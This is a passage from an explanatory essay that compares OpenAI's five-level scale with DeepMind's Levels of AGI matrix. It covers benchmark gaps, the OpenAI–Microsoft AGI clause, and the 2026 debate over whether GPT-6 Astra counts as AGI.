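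The paper profiles three hypothetical systems but doesn't rate any real ones. Good benchmarks exist for some faculties, but the researchers found large gaps in the benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the better benchmarks are public, so models may have been trained on the answers. The researchers concluded that existing benchmarks could not reliably measure the ten faculties, and were working with academics to build private benchmarks.

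Even a complete set of tests would leave out a lot. The profile does not include speed, although a system that books a flight in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. It also does not cover a system's tendencies, such as how willing it is to take risks or how well it follows human values. The researchers therefore want separate tests of a system in the job it will do. They expect weaknesses in the ten faculties to cause trouble there, but acknowledge that this still needs evidence. A system that can't plan, for example, would presumably do badly at long projects.

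Evaluators also have to decide what counts as the system. The researchers prefer to test a model together with its built-in tools and other software, since that is what people use. But a test of historical knowledge no longer measures memory if it allows web searches. Even without web search, the surrounding software can make a large difference to the score. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which found no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, reports two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments. The model scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. An evaluator would have to choose between the two setups before giving GPT-6 Astra a percentile.

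## Where is AGI on each scale, and could either show that it has been reached?

OpenAI introduced its levels as a way to track progress toward AGI, but AGI is not one of them. Goldman pointed this out in *Fortune* the day after Bloomberg's story, and asked whether OpenAI would claim AGI at Level 5, at Level 4 or at a Level 6 it had not yet announced. Goldman also couldn't find a place on the scale for ASI, which OpenAI had talked about too. DeepMind's matrix has the opposite problem, because four levels in its general column have "AGI" in their names.

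### AGI on OpenAI's scale

The charter definition and OpenAI Level 5 differ, though The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, matched them. The match is a natural one because Level 5 is the top of the scale and most organizations need many kinds of work. But a system that ran a small translation agency would fit OpenAI Level 5, and it might be very bad at engineering or medicine and so not outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Another system might outperform people at most individual jobs but fail to coordinate hundreds of jobs, as a large company has to.

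Goldman's example for OpenAI Level 4 was AI that helps invent a cure for cancer. Such an invention would be a greater achievement than most paid work, but the charter definition requires breadth, and most paid work involves no invention. A highly autonomous system that outperformed accountants, paralegals, programmers and people in most other jobs would meet the charter definition without inventing anything, and would probably be at OpenAI Level 3.

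A system could therefore first meet the charter's definition of AGI at OpenAI's Level 3, 4 or 5, or even later if Level 5 only requires doing the work of a small, simple organization. Even if everyone agreed on a system's level, OpenAI would have to decide separately whether it was AGI.

### AGI in DeepMind's matrix

Morris and colleagues matched several existing definitions of AGI and related ideas to levels in their general column.

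| Definition | Closest level |
|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: the language models of 2023 already qualify, because they can handle so many topics and tasks | DeepMind Level 1, "Emerging AGI" |
| Legg: a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do | DeepMind Level 2, "Competent AGI" |
| Shanahan: AI that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human | DeepMind Level 2, "Competent AGI" |
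| Suleyman: AI that can accomplish complex, multi-step tasks in the open world | DeepMind Level 2, "Competent AGI" |
| OpenAI's charter | DeepMind Level 4, "Exceptional AGI" (at first "Virtuoso") |

"Levels of AGI" describes "Competent AGI" as probably the best match for many definitions of AGI. By the paper's matches, a system at the 80th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks would be an AGI to Legg but not to OpenAI, even if both agreed on its performance.

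Some of the matches are debatable. In Suleyman's proposed test, an AI has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Most skilled investors presumably can't do that, so the 50th percentile looks too low for this test.

Level 4 on DeepMind's scale may be too high for the OpenAI charter's definition of AGI. "Outperform humans" could mean doing better than nearly everyone in a job or only better than the typical worker, and a system slightly above the 50th percentile would meet the second standard. Morris and colleagues call the charter definition a "threshold of labor replacement", but they expect machines to start replacing workers one level lower, at "Expert AGI". The charter's requirement of high autonomy may be a better reason for choosing Level 4, the lowest general level at which they considered full autonomy likely, though they don't give that reason themselves.

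If the matches are roughly right, DeepMind's matrix could settle more arguments about AGI than OpenAI's scale. A system that reached "Exceptional AGI" would also satisfy most of the definitions lower in the column, while one that reached only "Competent AGI" would satisfy Legg's definition but not necessarily OpenAI's. Showing that a system had reached either level would require a benchmark that DeepMind's researchers have not supplied.

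### The Microsoft clause

For several years, OpenAI and Microsoft had money at stake in the definition of AGI. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. Under the structure Goldman described in 2024, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licenses and other commercial terms would not cover an AGI system. A lower threshold could therefore benefit OpenAI and hurt Microsoft. If the board had equated AGI with OpenAI's Level 3 rather than Level 5, Microsoft could have lost access to new systems much sooner.

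Goldman suspected that OpenAI had deliberately left AGI off its list, to avoid alarming people and to keep the option of announcing it suddenly. This was a guess, but the agreement did give OpenAI a reason not to commit itself.

A contract needs something more concrete than the charter definition, as Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out. Willison followed the companies' attempts to provide it:

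- **2023:** A new agreement, which The Information described in December 2024, counted AGI as achieved only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors. These came to about $100 billion.
- **October 2025:** An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel did so or through 2030, whichever came first.
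- **February 2026:** The companies stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed.
- **April 2026:** Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products became non-exclusive, with an end date of 2032. OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

Willison took that last phrase to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and The Verge came to the same conclusion.

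The profit test was easier to check than the charter definition, but it didn't measure capability. A chatbot at OpenAI Level 1 could generate $100 billion in profit if it had enough paying users, and a drug-discovery program in the narrow column of DeepMind's matrix could in principle do so too. A system that outperformed humans at everything might fail the test if competition kept its price close to its running costs.

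None of the versions of the clause Willison collected refers to OpenAI's five levels. The expert panel would at least have given outsiders a say. Once the clause ended, OpenAI could announce AGI without asking anyone to verify it, and doing so would no longer change what Microsoft was entitled to.

### Claims that a level or AGI had arrived

Altman's claims about the levels were informal. In September 2024 he put o1 at the beginning of OpenAI Level 2, and in November he said it could count as Level 2. By 2026 OpenAI's leaders were talking about AGI directly. In August Altman forecast that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI. He also called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

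OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). When asked at the briefing whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". One commentator took this as an admission that AGI had become a marketing term (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

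Brockman was more cautious in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which he recorded before the announcement. He expected the model before Astra, Astra itself or the one after it to cross most people's threshold for AGI. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognize, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought the real question was whether a system could learn from its users and adapt to their needs. This was yet another standard, since neither the charter definition nor the five levels mention learning. Brockman did not refer to the levels in the interview.

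OpenAI has also defined AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans OpenAI meant and what the systems had to be smarter at. Johnson also objected to the charter definition, because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. Under that definition, a change in the labor market could make a system an AGI or stop it from being one.

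Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived with Astra. AGI Society noted that neither Huang nor Brockman had given a definition, a test or a threshold.

Shane Legg, one of the researchers behind DeepMind's levels, disagreed with both of them in a *Financial Times* interview later that month. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Legg considered it premature to say that AGI had arrived. A Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), adds that he thought Astra fell short even of OpenAI's own definition, which it paraphrases as being able to do most economically valuable cognitive work. This paraphrase is easier to meet than the charter's wording, which also requires a system to outperform humans and be highly autonomous.

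Legg held to an earlier forecast of a 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. That term is presumably close to his original idea of AGI, which Morris and colleagues matched to the level "Competent AGI". If it is, the forecast implies that he would still have rated Astra below that level. But Legg did not place Astra on DeepMind's scale in either account of the interview.

Legg and his colleagues had also begun to use a broader definition. He is one of three directors of the DeepMind Institute, which Google DeepMind launched in September 2026 as a platform for essays about AGI. According to Constantin, its launch essay reserves the term AGI for a system with every cognitive ability that the human brain has. The directors wrote that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, though they expected those gaps to close soon. Under the 2023 rule, a system can fail a minority of tasks and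 still be a "Competent AGI", but it would not be an AGI by the institute's definition if it failed them because it lacked one of those abilities.

Brockman and Legg were therefore arguing partly about definitions. But Legg also made a factual claim, that Astra fell short of OpenAI's own definition, and comparing Astra with people across most kinds of work could test it.

虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business and technology site, lists three answers that OpenAI executives gave about AGI: that it would arrive before the end of the year, that it was 80 percent of the way there, and, from Brockman, that it was a spiritual concept. The essay argues that this disagreement proves AGI had not arrived, since a real arrival would have ended the debate. The argument is weak because people with different definitions could keep disagreeing about any system.

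### Where the systems of 2026 might rank

Neither Brockman nor Legg used his company's levels, so anyone placing Astra on either scale has to apply the published wording to what people have reported about it. The placements here are informal, and neither company has endorsed them.

Astra arguably meets Bloomberg's description of OpenAI's Level 3. According to 虎嗅网, it can work by itself for several days on tasks that span different occupations. It can also operate ordinary software through the screen, which Brockman described to Stratechery as "almost this universal connector" because an AI has no other way to use many programs.

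Reliability is the main reason for doubt. According to 虎嗅网, Astra can work independently for 12 hours at a 50 percent success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80 percent. Such figures usually refer to how long a person would need for the task. An evaluator who required Astra to reliably complete work that takes a person several days would not place it at OpenAI's Level 3. In 2024, The Decoder reported that Suleyman, then head of Microsoft's AI division, predicted reliable agents would take until GPT-6. GPT-6 is now out, and whether its agents are reliable still depends on the success rate a user will accept.

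OpenAI's models clearly meet the weaker wording for OpenAI Level 4, "AI that can aid in invention". Brockman told Stratechery that a model had spent the last month before a deadline optimizing Jalapeño, a chip OpenAI was designing. When the engineers later studied the changes, they found improvements that had been on their own list but they would never have gotten to.

The stronger wording, AI that comes up with innovations itself, fits OpenAI's results in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed an internal model's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it published many more mathematical results. People had posed the problem, but a human mathematician who solved it would certainly count as an innovator.

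AGI Society points out that the Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra, which OpenAI used afterward to formalize and verify it, and that when abilities are spread over several systems, no single system necessarily has them all. This matters for OpenAI's scale because in 2024 OpenAI executives placed the company as a whole at Level 1 and didn't rate each model separately. OpenAI could now claim Level 4 on the same basis, but a claim that Astra has reached Level 4 would need separate evidence.

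There is little sign of OpenAI Level 5. 虎嗅网 describes a small San Francisco shop that an AI ran autonomously. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved time off too readily and lost $62,000 in the first four months. OpenAI's wording doesn't require the organization to do well, so someone could cite this shop as an example of Level 5, though most people would presumably expect a Level 5 system to perform better.

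A rating on DeepMind's scale would need different evidence, because the scale compares a system with skilled adults. AGI Society collected Astra's scores on many benchmarks, including 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (advanced mathematics problems), 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use), and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. None of these scores shows what percentage of skilled adults Astra outperforms. Few mathematicians could come near 97.6 percent on that FrontierMath tier, so Astra is probably at least "Exceptional" at that kind of mathematics. But 41.4 percent on AutomationBench could be above or below the median skilled worker's score, and only testing skilled workers on the same tasks would show which.

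ARC-AGI-3 compares AI systems with people, and Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the benchmark's levels. But ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that the benchmark measures how well a system adapts to something new, which is only one part of human intelligence.

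A case for "Competent AGI" is still plausible. DeepMind's researchers rated the chatbots of 2023 "Emerging" partly because they were weak at mathematics, a reason that no longer applies. Walsh expected to find that Astra fails at "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do", but a few such failures would not rule out the rating.

Learning could be a more serious obstacle. Astra invents its own notation in unfamiliar environments, but according to 虎嗅网 it discards the notation afterward and can't build on it in later tasks. If evaluators required lasting learning, this alone could keep Astra at "Emerging AGI". Morris and colleagues put the charter definition at "Exceptional AGI", which would require the 99th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. Astra's published scores come nowhere near establishing that.
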